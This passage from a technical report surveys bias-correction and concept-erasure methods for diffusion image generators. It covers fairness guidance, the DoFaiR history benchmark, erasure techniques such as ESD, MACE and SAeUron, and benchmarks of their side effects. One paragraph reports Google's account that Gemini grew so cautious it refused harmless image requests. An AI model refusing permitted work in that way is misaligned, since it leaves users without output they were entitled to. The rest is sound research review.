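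Shukla and colleagues' method, InterMit, instead lets the user say which attributes matter most. It uses the BiasConnect scores to pick the correction that should help most overall, applies it, measures the bias again and repeats if necessary. InterMit reached an average bias of 0.33 in 2.38 steps, compared with 0.52 in 3.15 steps for the conventional approach.

### Less variety within each group

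A set of pictures can have the right number of women and men and still show people who look much alike. Fairness guidance can pull pictures towards typical examples, as ordinary guidance does. In an example from *Debias Anything*, a face generator produced six women from six random starts, one looking away from the camera and another turning her head. Fairness guidance turned three of them into men and made the faces sharper, but all six now faced straight ahead in the centre of the frame.

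The method therefore has an optional diversity term. At chosen steps, the program estimates the finished picture, adds noise to it and removes the noise again. A typical picture comes back almost unchanged, while an unusual one drifts towards something more common. The program measures this drift in the embedding space already used for fairness, and adjusts each picture to increase the drift. In the example, one woman then looked older, and one man had a moustache and his head turned away.

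The paper measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. Its tests used a smaller face generator and five sets of 5,000 pictures. Adding the diversity term to gender guidance raised the score from 6.26 to 6.43 and brought the gender shares closer to even. For glasses, the score rose from 6.62 to 6.91, but FID got slightly worse, from 11.47 to 12.38.

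These gains are consistent but small. Measuring how much variety the fairness guidance had removed would require the unguided model's score under the same conditions. The nearest figure is 5.94, from an earlier test with 1,000 pictures. The comparison is rough because scores in these experiments rise somewhat with the number of pictures, but it gives no sign of a large loss. Adding men to a set that was mostly women also makes it more varied, which could offset a loss of variety in the poses in the overall score. The evidence for collapsing poses is therefore mainly the example pictures.

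Image quality can also suffer. *LightFair* warns that removing bias may harm it, and so doesn't use its altered text encoder in the first steps of generation. The comparison in *Debias Anything* suggests that the effect depends on the method. Measured against real photographs of faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID (lower is better) of 120.1 without correction, 161.5 after fine-tuning, and 113.8 with Debias Anything's gender guidance.

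### When a range of people is historically wrong

A varied set of people is reasonable for "a photo of a firefighter", but some prompts determine who should appear. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, DoFaiR, to measure how often requests for diversity produce historically inaccurate images.

The benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry lists a historical event, a role in it, the groups present and the most common group. GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the events and roles, then labelled the groups using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

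The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the people in each role, then repeated the requests with one of two additions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the other described a world in which anyone could have the role, whatever their skin colour, race or gender. They used FairFace to classify the faces into seven racial groups or two genders.

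The main score is the share of categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. For example, if everyone in a role was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian faces, two of the seven categories are wrong, so the score is 5/7, or 71%. The table gives the average scores for race, in percent.

| Request | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 64.9 | 63.7 |
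| "Diverse groups" | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| "Anyone could have the role" | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| "Diverse groups", with retrieved facts | 68.6 | – |
| "Anyone could have the role", with retrieved facts | 69.5 | – |

Wan and colleagues report that the two additions cut factual accuracy by 11.03% on average. This appears to be a relative fall for DALL-E 3, whose scores dropped by 7 to 9 percentage points across race and gender. The race results are more reliable, because DALL-E 3's gender results with the "diverse groups" addition match Stable Diffusion 2's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

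Removing the request for diversity would not by itself make the pictures accurate, because about a third of the racial categories were wrong even without it. Errors by FairFace probably account for some of that.

The remedy in the last two rows is called Fact-Augmented Intervention. A language model adds facts about who took part in the event to the prompt before it reaches the image model. In one version the language model generates these facts unaided, and in the version shown here it draws them from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Simply telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. Its output sometimes included the fact that only men had taken part, followed by a plan to include women anyway, because the prompt contained a request for diversity.

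The version that used retrieved facts got higher race scores than the plain requests. But the test favours this version because it searches Wikipedia in the same way as the process that produced the benchmark's answers. It would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

A similar failure happened in a widely used product, Google's chatbot Gemini, which gained image generation in early February 2024. Users soon found that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse requests for images of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

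The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might want that when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. Raghavan said the feature failed because the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, and because the model became so cautious over time that it refused harmless requests. He didn't describe the tuning in the post, so it isn't clear whether Gemini added words to prompts, as the DoFaiR experiments did.

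Fair Diffusion could make the same kind of mistake if "soldier" were in its lookup table and someone asked for soldiers at a particular battle in 1815.

Newer generators are hard to check for this problem because few periods and places have usable demographic records. *Synthetic History* (2025), a benchmark of how diffusion models depict the past, uses a language model to estimate which groups would plausibly have taken part in an activity in a given period. It describes these estimates as a coarse approximation that inherits the language model's biases. The estimates can reveal extreme errors but not small ones.

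### What should the shares be?

All of these methods need a target, and most of the research uses equal shares for each group. *LightFair* also aims to make pictures of every group equally good.

Equal shares make the most sense for prompts that don't specify the person's gender or race. "A photo of a doctor" describes a woman as well as it does a man, and a product with users around the world can't match every country's statistics. Equal shares also avoid repeating the results of past discrimination in new pictures. But the target depends on how people are grouped. Each of the four racial groups in the EFA experiments gets 25% of the pictures, while each of FairFace's seven would get about 14%.

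The argument for matching real-world shares is that people may treat pictures as information. If an article about the fire service shows equal numbers of women and men, readers may not realise that few firefighters are women, and may see no reason to change that. The argument is even stronger for historical scenes, where a false mix misrepresents what happened. However, it is difficult to choose which population and year to match. A realistic share also does little for someone who requests a single picture. If 8% of firefighters are women, that person will get a man 92% of the time.

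A third option is to let users decide, as InterMit does. Users know what a picture is for, and a recruitment poster may need a different mix from a documentary. But many people will never set a target, so the developer still has to choose a default. *Debias Anything* points out that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also exclude the group by setting its share to zero, and that the method does not determine which mix is fair.

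These positions conflict less than they seem to. Raghavan defends showing a range of people for open prompts, but says Gemini should follow a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" and respect a cultural or historical setting. Few people would object to either exception. The disagreement is about open prompts set in the present day, such as "a photo of a firefighter", which most fairness research uses.

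### Judging gender and race by appearance

Whatever the target, researchers have to count who appears in the images, usually with a classifier that labels faces. Wan and colleagues stress that their labels describe traits visible in the pictures, not identities that people have chosen for themselves. Generated people have no such identities. Researchers can check a classifier against what viewers see, but viewers may disagree, especially about race, which Gandikota and colleagues consider hard even for humans to classify.

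Gandikota and colleagues also worried that giving a model visual features to represent non-binary people could create new stereotypes, since non-binary people don't look any particular way. A correction that works through appearance may be unable to include them fairly.

Still, without counting, skews such as the one among firefighters would be much harder to demonstrate or correct. How far to trust the counts depends on the attribute and the categories. In *Debias Anything*, for example, the program steered some pictures towards "a young person", which probably produced many people in their twenties. FairFace's age categories in that test were 0 to 19, 20 to 59, and 60 or over, so it would have classified those people as middle-aged even if the steering had worked.

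## How is a concept erased from a model?

Concept erasure tries to stop a concept from appearing at all, even when a prompt names it, whereas fairness methods change how often an attribute appears. If Van Gogh's style has been erased, someone who asks for olive trees in that style will still get a picture, so the erasure method either determines what that picture shows or leaves it to chance.

### Steering away during generation

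Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) was the forerunner of semantic guidance. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* to suppress a list of unwanted themes such as violence and hate, but the text can name anything, including an artist. At each step the U-Net makes a third noise estimate, for the unwanted text c_S, and the program subtracts a correction γ inside the usual guidance formula:

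$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\bigr), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

The factor μ decides which of the latent's numbers to correct. For each number, the program computes the difference d between the estimate for the user's prompt and the estimate for the unwanted text:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\, s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

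The scale s_S is large, usually between 100 and 3,000, so μ is nearly always 0 or 1. (The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but the text describes a cap at 1.)

In the earlier guidance example, the estimate was 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with it, and guidance raised it to 0.95. If the estimate for the unwanted text is 0.50, then d is −0.20, μ is 1 and γ is 0.30, so the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −1.30. If the estimate for the unwanted text is 0.25 instead, d is 0.05, which is above the medium setting's threshold of 0.01, so the result stays at 0.95.

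SLD has no named substitute. Ideally the picture shows the same scene without the concept, and the threshold and a warm-up period are there to protect everything else. The paper offers four strengths. The weakest waits 15 steps before correcting anything, while the strongest starts at once and sets the threshold so high that it corrects nearly every number. With μ equal to 1 everywhere, the formula becomes

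$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\bigr)$$

This is almost the same as a negative prompt, a common technique that replaces the unprompted estimate with the estimate for the unwanted text. The similarity explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that the strongest setting often behaved like a negative prompt and changed pictures a lot.

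The extra estimate increases U-Net computation by about 50%. Image quality fell somewhat, with FID rising from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting. In a user study, people judged the corrected images at least as good as the originals about 63% of the time. The paper describes this as a slight preference for SLD, but the figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that people preferred SLD.

SLD works only if the model has learned the concept, because the third estimate determines the direction of steering. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data.

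### Training the model to steer away

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) builds a similar push into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), some of whom later developed UCE, describe it in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the name of the concept and no images. To erase Van Gogh's style, the training goes like this:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one, with weights θ*, and train the other, with weights θ.
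2. Use the copy in training to partly denoise a random latent with the prompt "Van Gogh", stopping at a random step.
3. Ask the frozen copy for two noise estimates for that latent, one with the prompt and one without.
4. Combine the two into a target on the far side of the unprompted estimate.
5. Adjust θ so that the prompted estimate of the copy in training moves closer to the target.
6. Repeat for 1,000 updates.

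With c as the embedding of "Van Gogh", the loss is the squared distance to the target:

$$\Bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \Bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Suppose the frozen model estimates one number as 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.10. With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the name now lowers the estimate by 0.10 instead of raising it. With η = 3, the target is 0.20 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.10.

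Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal when someone generates a picture. If η = 1 and training leaves the unprompted estimate at 0.20, the guided value for "Van Gogh" is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the original model.

The target comes from a goal stated in probabilities:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Erasing a concept c should make a picture x less likely the more strongly the original model associates x with c. Noise estimates correspond to gradients of log-probabilities, up to sign and scale, so dividing probabilities becomes subtracting noise estimates. The result is the classifier-free guidance formula with a guidance scale of −η.

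In a small study, 13 participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same person. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. Erasing the artist with ESD lowered the imitations' average to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

ESD's loss covers only prompts for the target concept, so it doesn't penalise changes to other concepts, such as Monet's style. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring both related and unrelated concepts. Only the strength η and the choice of weights to train protect them. In a test that erased nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83% to 92%, but the drop in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

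Gandikota and colleagues use two versions of their erasure method: ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. They reason that cross-attention contributes features of a car when the prompt contains the word "car", while self-attention, which passes information between parts of the image, contributes them whether or not the word appears. ESD-x therefore suits styles named in the prompt. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, images in other artists' styles also lost some of their character. They used ESD-u for objects and nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't name them.

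Later papers don't always describe this split correctly. *EMMA* (2025) mentions only the cross-attention layers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says that ESD trains either cross-attention or "non-attention" modules, which would leave out self-attention. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes the split as the original paper does.

ESD takes much less compute than retraining. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues presented the erasure as permanent, even against users who have the weights. Later work such as *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) tests that claim by training erased models further.

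### Choosing what appears instead

ESD steers a model away from a concept without specifying a replacement, which can give odd results. After the researchers erased "church", some pictures lost the crosses but kept the building. Concept Ablation, from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), requires the user to name a substitute, called an anchor. Grumpy Cat becomes "cat", R2D2 becomes "robot", and a Van Gogh becomes an ordinary painting.

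To erase Grumpy Cat, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. During training, the program adds noise to one of these pictures and asks the model for two noise estimates, one for the original prompt and one for the same prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". It then trains the model to make the two agree:

$$\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}})\bigr] \bigr\rVert$$

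The "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor's estimate as fixed and changes only the target's. The model being trained produces both estimates, which avoids keeping a second copy in memory, but the anchor could drift. To limit this drift, another term trains the model in the usual way on the cat pictures with their original prompts. This matters here because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so a careless edit could change how the model draws all cats. Erasing each concept takes about five minutes.

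Kumari and colleagues also tried training the model to do badly on pictures of the target, without a substitute concept. Over time the model produced noisy images, and closely related concepts degraded more.

The table compares possible targets for the number used above, assuming that "painting" gives an estimate of 0.24 and that the unprompted estimate stays at 0.20.

| "Van Gogh" should act like | Estimate for "Van Gogh" | After guidance at 7.5 |
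|---|---|---|
| Itself (no edit) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "Painting" (Concept Ablation) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| An empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Its own opposite (ESD, η = 1) | 0.10 | −0.55 |

Replacing a concept with a broader category is often most useful to users. Someone who asks for olive trees by Van Gogh still gets a painting of olive trees. But a broad category can include the erased concept. If "tool" replaces "chain saw", the model may still occasionally draw a chain saw. An empty prompt avoids naming anything, but it gives the model little to draw if the concept was the whole request. Steering the model away from the concept, past the result of an empty prompt, should suppress the concept most strongly but give the least control over what replaces it.

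*All but One* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures, while Concept Ablation also affects similar concepts.

Kumari and colleagues describe their method as robust to the choice of anchor, because "British Shorthair" and "Felidae" (the cat family) also worked for Grumpy Cat. All three anchors refer to cats, though, so the test is weak evidence that more distant substitutes would work.

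### Erasing many concepts at once

A model provider may need to erase a hundred artists. Training the model to erase them one after another can undo earlier erasures, and training it to erase them all together makes the edits interfere with one another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced *MACE* (mass concept erasure), which combines closed-form edits with a small amount of training for each concept, and tested it on up to 100 concepts.

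The erasure begins with the words around the target word, because their embeddings also carry some of its meaning. In one example, researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore edits the key and value matrices with a formula like UCE's. The edit aims to give the words around "airplane" in a prompt the keys and values they would have if "sky" replaced it. The substitute can be a broader category or, as here, a generic concept. A preservation term keeps the matrices' outputs for ordinary image captions close to their original values.

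This edit does not change the keys and values of "airplane" itself, to avoid affecting other concepts that share the same words. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes the formula as redirecting the target's own embedding, which is how UCE works.

The target's own words come next. For each concept, MACE trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

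$$\hat W_k = W'_k + BD$$

If W′_k were a 768 by 768 matrix, changing every entry independently would mean setting 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 4, B and D together would contain only 6,144.

The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks where the airplane is. The adapter then learns to reduce the attention that this area pays to the word "airplane":

$$\min \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l} \lVert A_{t,l}^{i} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

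A is the attention map of token i in layer l at noise level t, M is the mask, and S is the set of tokens that name the target. If the word gets no attention there, it can't add an airplane to the image.

The training concentrates on the later steps of generation, when little noise remains. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton looks much like a portrait of anyone else called Bill, so changing those steps could affect all of them. Lu and colleagues found that focusing on the later steps helps most when the erased names share words, and only slightly otherwise.

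Finally, MACE has to merge the adapters. A weighted average dilutes them, since with 100 concepts each adapter would have only a hundredth of its effect. MACE instead looks for one matrix W* that treats each concept's embeddings as that concept's own adapter would:

$$\min_{W^*}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lVert W^* e_{ij} - (W'_k + \Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{p} \lVert W^* e_p - W_k e_p\rVert^2$$

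The embeddings e_ij belong to concept i, ΔW_i is its adapter, and the e_p are embeddings to preserve. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution, but as with UCE, a long list of concepts can force compromises. *MOSAIC* (2026) has since applied the same rule to a newer kind of generator.

The separate adapters account for most of the computation. Carter (2025) notes in *ACE* that training and merging them can take a long time when there are many. ACE instead starts with a closed-form step that scales down the keys and values of the concept's tokens, then briefly fine-tunes the model on varied descriptions of the concept.

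### Repeating the edit on what remains

After a closed-form edit redirects a word, a different embedding may still produce the old output. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain UCE, the new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. But it also sends (−0.33, 1.33) to (1, 0), the output that (1, 0) produced before the edit.

RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, finds and erases traces of a concept that remain after a UCE edit. It computes the embedding whose keys and values after the edit come closest to those the target concept had before it. The match is only approximate, because one embedding has to fit the matrices of every cross-attention layer, but Gong and colleagues found it close enough to bring back the erased concept. RECE then applies the UCE formula again to erase this embedding,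 and can repeat the cycle.

The leftover embedding doesn't correspond to any particular word, and erasing it directly made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the embedding's length. Erasing an embedding of all zeros would change nothing, so erasing a shorter one should change the matrices less. The penalty also makes the match less exact, so the gentler edit may miss part of what remains of the concept.

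RECE uses the same substitute as the UCE edit and keeps UCE's preservation list and general penalty on changes to the weights. Gong and colleagues ran one extra cycle for artistic styles and three for unsafe content. The whole edit takes about three seconds because each step is computed directly from a formula.

### Changing internal features

The last two methods leave the weights alone and change the activations inside the U-Net as it runs.

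SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja (2025) introduced in *SAeUron*, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then to rebuild the list from that description. If x is a list of activations, the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

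TopK keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close to x as possible, without using labels for what any feature should mean. Because only a few features can be active at a time, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a butterfly or a brick texture.

In SAeUron, x is the 1,280 activations at one of 16 × 16 positions in the image, taken from a single block of the U-Net. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects. To erase butterflies, the method does the following:

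1. Measure each feature's average activation on pictures with butterflies and on pictures without them, as a share of all feature activity in each group.
2. Select the features whose share is much higher with butterflies. On average, fewer than two features per object were enough.
3. While the model generates a picture, check whether a selected feature is more active than its usual average.
4. If it is, multiply its activation by a negative number, rebuild the activations and pass them on to the next block.

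For example, if a feature's average activation on butterfly pictures is 2 and the multiplier is −1, an activation of 3 becomes 3 × 2 × (−1) = −6. This does more than switch the feature off, because a negative activation pushes the picture in the opposite direction.

The autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, so the program adds the missing part back. This leaves everything outside the selected features unchanged. The method doesn't name a substitute for the erased concept, so the rest of the prompt determines what appears in its place.

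One autoencoder can be used for many concepts, and people can check where a feature is active before they block it. The method slows generation by about 10%, and training requires a lot of storage for activations. It also depends on the autoencoder having learned suitable features. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on the same 50 styles and 20 objects that they later erased, and report lower accuracy for concepts that were not in its training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that training without labels can spread one concept over several features, and uses labels in training to avoid this.

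*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces activations with ones recorded from a different prompt. A language model wrote ten captions containing the target concept and a similar version of each without it. For "church", one pair might be "a church on a hill" and "a cottage on a hill". The program runs both captions in each pair as prompts and records the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the image separately.

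It then scores how important each activation is under the two prompts. A mask M selects activations that matter more with the church than without it, subject to a threshold. In later pictures, the program replaces only those:

$$x' = M \odot \bar x_{\text{without}} + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here x stands for the current activations, and x̄_without, the substitute, is the average of the activations recorded from the paired prompts without a church.

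The mask provides most of the protection for other content. In a test that erased nudity, replacing every activation worsened FID on ordinary captions from 17.00 to 84.57, while the masked version scored 16.65. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to cross-attention layers with the same settings, which left 206 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 6 for the feed-forward layers and 665 for the original model. The settings may have suited the feed-forward layers better.

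ActErase needs no training, and preparing it to erase one concept took 293 seconds. Unlike SAeUron, it doesn't check whether the concept is present, so it replaces the selected activations in every picture. Each extra concept enlarges the mask that selects those activations. When the researchers erased several harmful themes together, the model almost stopped drawing people.

### The methods side by side

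| Method | What it alters | What should appear instead | Protection for other concepts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | Noise estimate | The same scene without the concept | Threshold and warm-up | A third noise estimate per step |
| ESD | Cross-attention weights (ESD-x) or the other U-Net weights (ESD-u) | Nothing specified | Choice of weights and strength | 1,000 training updates |
| Concept Ablation | Usually the key and value matrices | A chosen anchor, such as "cat" | Ordinary training on anchor pictures | About five minutes per concept |
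| MACE | Key and value matrices | A broader category or generic concept | Preservation terms, and training on later steps | Eight pictures and one adapter per concept |
| RECE | Key and value matrices | The substitute from the UCE edit | Preservation list and two penalties | About three seconds |
| SAeUron | Activations after one U-Net block | Whatever the rest of the prompt suggests | Changes only selected features, and only when they are active | Training an autoencoder, then 10% slower generation |
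| ActErase | Feed-forward activations | Content from a similar prompt without the concept | Mask | About five minutes of preparation per concept |

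## What happens to other concepts when one is erased?

Early results suggested that erasing one concept did little harm to the rest. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on Imagenette, ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as church, golf ball and French horn. They erased one class at a time, generated 500 pictures per class, and ran an image classifier on them. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased class and rose from 78.2% to 79.8% on the other nine. With ESD-u, accuracy fell to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the others. The UCE results were achieved without a list of concepts to preserve.

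The researchers also erased up to 1,000 artists at once, this time preserving any of the 1,000 they didn't erase. They measured the results on ordinary captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
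| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Erasing up to 100 artists hardly changes image quality. At 500, quality collapses and the pictures no longer match their captions. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Alternatively, because each erased name redirects one embedding and embeddings have only 768 dimensions, erasing 500 names could redirect most of the space that ordinary words also use. The preservation list shrinks as the edit list grows, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

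### A harder test

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports far more damage. Its benchmark, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects. Each object appears alone and with any combination of a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". There are three options for each attribute, which makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt. Two of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report: SPM, which adds small adapters to the model, and AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training, meaning it trains the model against inputs likely to bring the concept back. If the target is "car", all 64 car prompts should stop producing cars, and prompts for the other 78 objects should work as before. The table gives the results in percent, as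 measured by CLIP. The last column covers attribute leakage, which is explained below.

| Method | Erased objects that still appear | Other objects that still appear | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
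| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Three vision-language models, which answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, gave figures within three percentage points of these. The results also changed little when the test was repeated on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with four of the methods.

Erasing a concept had the largest side effects on closely related objects. Erasing "cup" left cups in only about 8 to 10% of pictures, but it also cut the rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41 and 48%. Erasing "blue couch" stopped the models from drawing a blue chair.

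Comparing how easily different objects were erased is misleading because the unedited model drew some of them much less often than others. Forks, beds and toasters seemed the easiest to erase, but the unedited model produced them only 37 to 38% of the time. Cars, couches and teddy bears, which it nearly always drew, seemed the hardest, and they still appeared in 68 to 73% of pictures after editing with RECE.

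Erasing a broad category hardly affected its members. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced vehicles 92 to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The figures were lower for kitchen and indoor objects, at 57 to 66%. The overall result is unsurprising, since the edit redirects the embedding of one word, and "car" has a different embedding from "vehicle". The user has to state which related concepts the erasure should cover, because the word alone doesn't specify them. Someone who erases "vehicle" probably wants cars to go too, while someone who erases "English springer" wants to keep other dogs.

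Attribute leakage happens when an attribute of the erased object appears on something else. Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave one object an attribute and added a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After they erased "bench", the model drew a wooden bird. The unedited model already put the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of pictures, and erasure raised this by 17 to 26 percentage points. The attention maps suggest that this happens because the edit suppresses the bench but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, and the attention to that word moves to the bird.

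The researchers then tried also erasing an object's variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing the variants one at a time suppressed the object much better than erasing them all together. After a joint erasure of all 63 variants, the models still drew couches. But the comparison measures only how often the target appears, and erasing one at a time may damage the model more. In the UCE experiments, Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD did more damage when they erased artists one after another.

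### Why do the tests disagree?

Imagenette has only one class each for dogs, fish, buildings and musical instruments, so it can't show whether erasing English springers also ruins a model's images of other spaniels. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) also concludes that tasks as simple as Imagenette fail to measure how well erasure works.

Damage to close neighbours can't fully explain SEE's low averages, though. If five of the 78 other objects fell to 0% and the rest stayed at 92%, the average would still be 86%, far above the 67% for UCE. *EMMA*, a benchmark that includes the same 79 objects, used plain prompts and found that randomly chosen other objects fell only from 94.4% to 93.4% after UCE. SEE's prompts may be part of the reason. Of every 64, 63 specify a size, colour or material, sometimes in unusual combinations such as a metallic giraffe, and an edit might disrupt these combinations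 more easily. But the unedited model handled them well, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

The effect on other concepts also depends on how many are erased together. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased five Imagenette classes at once and measured accuracy on the other five. It fell from 78.0% to 47.4% with MACE, 44.2% with Concept Ablation, 41.2% with ESD and 23.4% with UCE. UCE had seemed harmless when Gandikota and colleagues erased the same classes one at a time.

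Even so, the two teams probably ran UCE at different strengths. When Gandikota and colleagues erased all ten classes together, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02. Bui and colleagues saw it fall from 26.4 to 21.4 after erasing five.

### Damage is mostly local

To see which concepts suffer, Bui and colleagues chose 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased concepts one at a time, with an empty prompt as the substitute, and generated 500 pictures of every concept after each erasure. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

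$$\Delta(e, j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

G₀(j) is the share of pictures for which a classifier has j among its top five guesses before the edit, and G_e(j) is the share afterwards. The researchers treat these values as a graph in which the points are concepts and the strength of each link is the damage.

Erasing one concept usually has little effect on others. Erasing English springers removed them entirely and sharply reduced the other four dog breeds, but had little effect on vehicles or equipment. Erasing one concept can also harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first.

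Oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) were the two exceptions. Pictures of them got worse whatever the researchers erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh's style. Even before any erasure, the model drew them correctly in only about 60 to 80% of pictures. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were bell cotes and projectors, which that model also drew poorly.

Weakly learned concepts may be damaged like this even without any special link to the target. In the bell-curve model used earlier for professions, an edit that lowers every picture's score by 0.5 would take a concept from 99% recognisable to about 97%, which is barely noticeable, but would take one that starts at 60% down to about 40%, which is obvious.

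Benchmarks tend to leave such concepts out. *EMMA* excludes celebrities that the original model can't draw reliably, and EraseBench, described below, drops concepts that models consistently fail to draw. This makes it easier to tell what an edit has changed, but it also removes the concepts that the edit is most likely to damage.

The choice of substitute made a large difference. Bui and colleagues compared seven substitutes for one concept in each group:

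- A synonym did the least damage but also erased the target least.
- A close relative that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved other concepts best.
- The general category, such as "dog", still harmed related concepts and sometimes weakened the erasure.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

They then built Adaptive Guided Erasure, a method that searches for a suitable substitute during training. In the test that erased five Imagenette classes, it kept accuracy on the other five at 73.6%, compared with 55.2% for the next best method. It was slightly less thorough than most of its rivals, and the erased classes still appeared in 1.9% of the pictures generated from their prompts.

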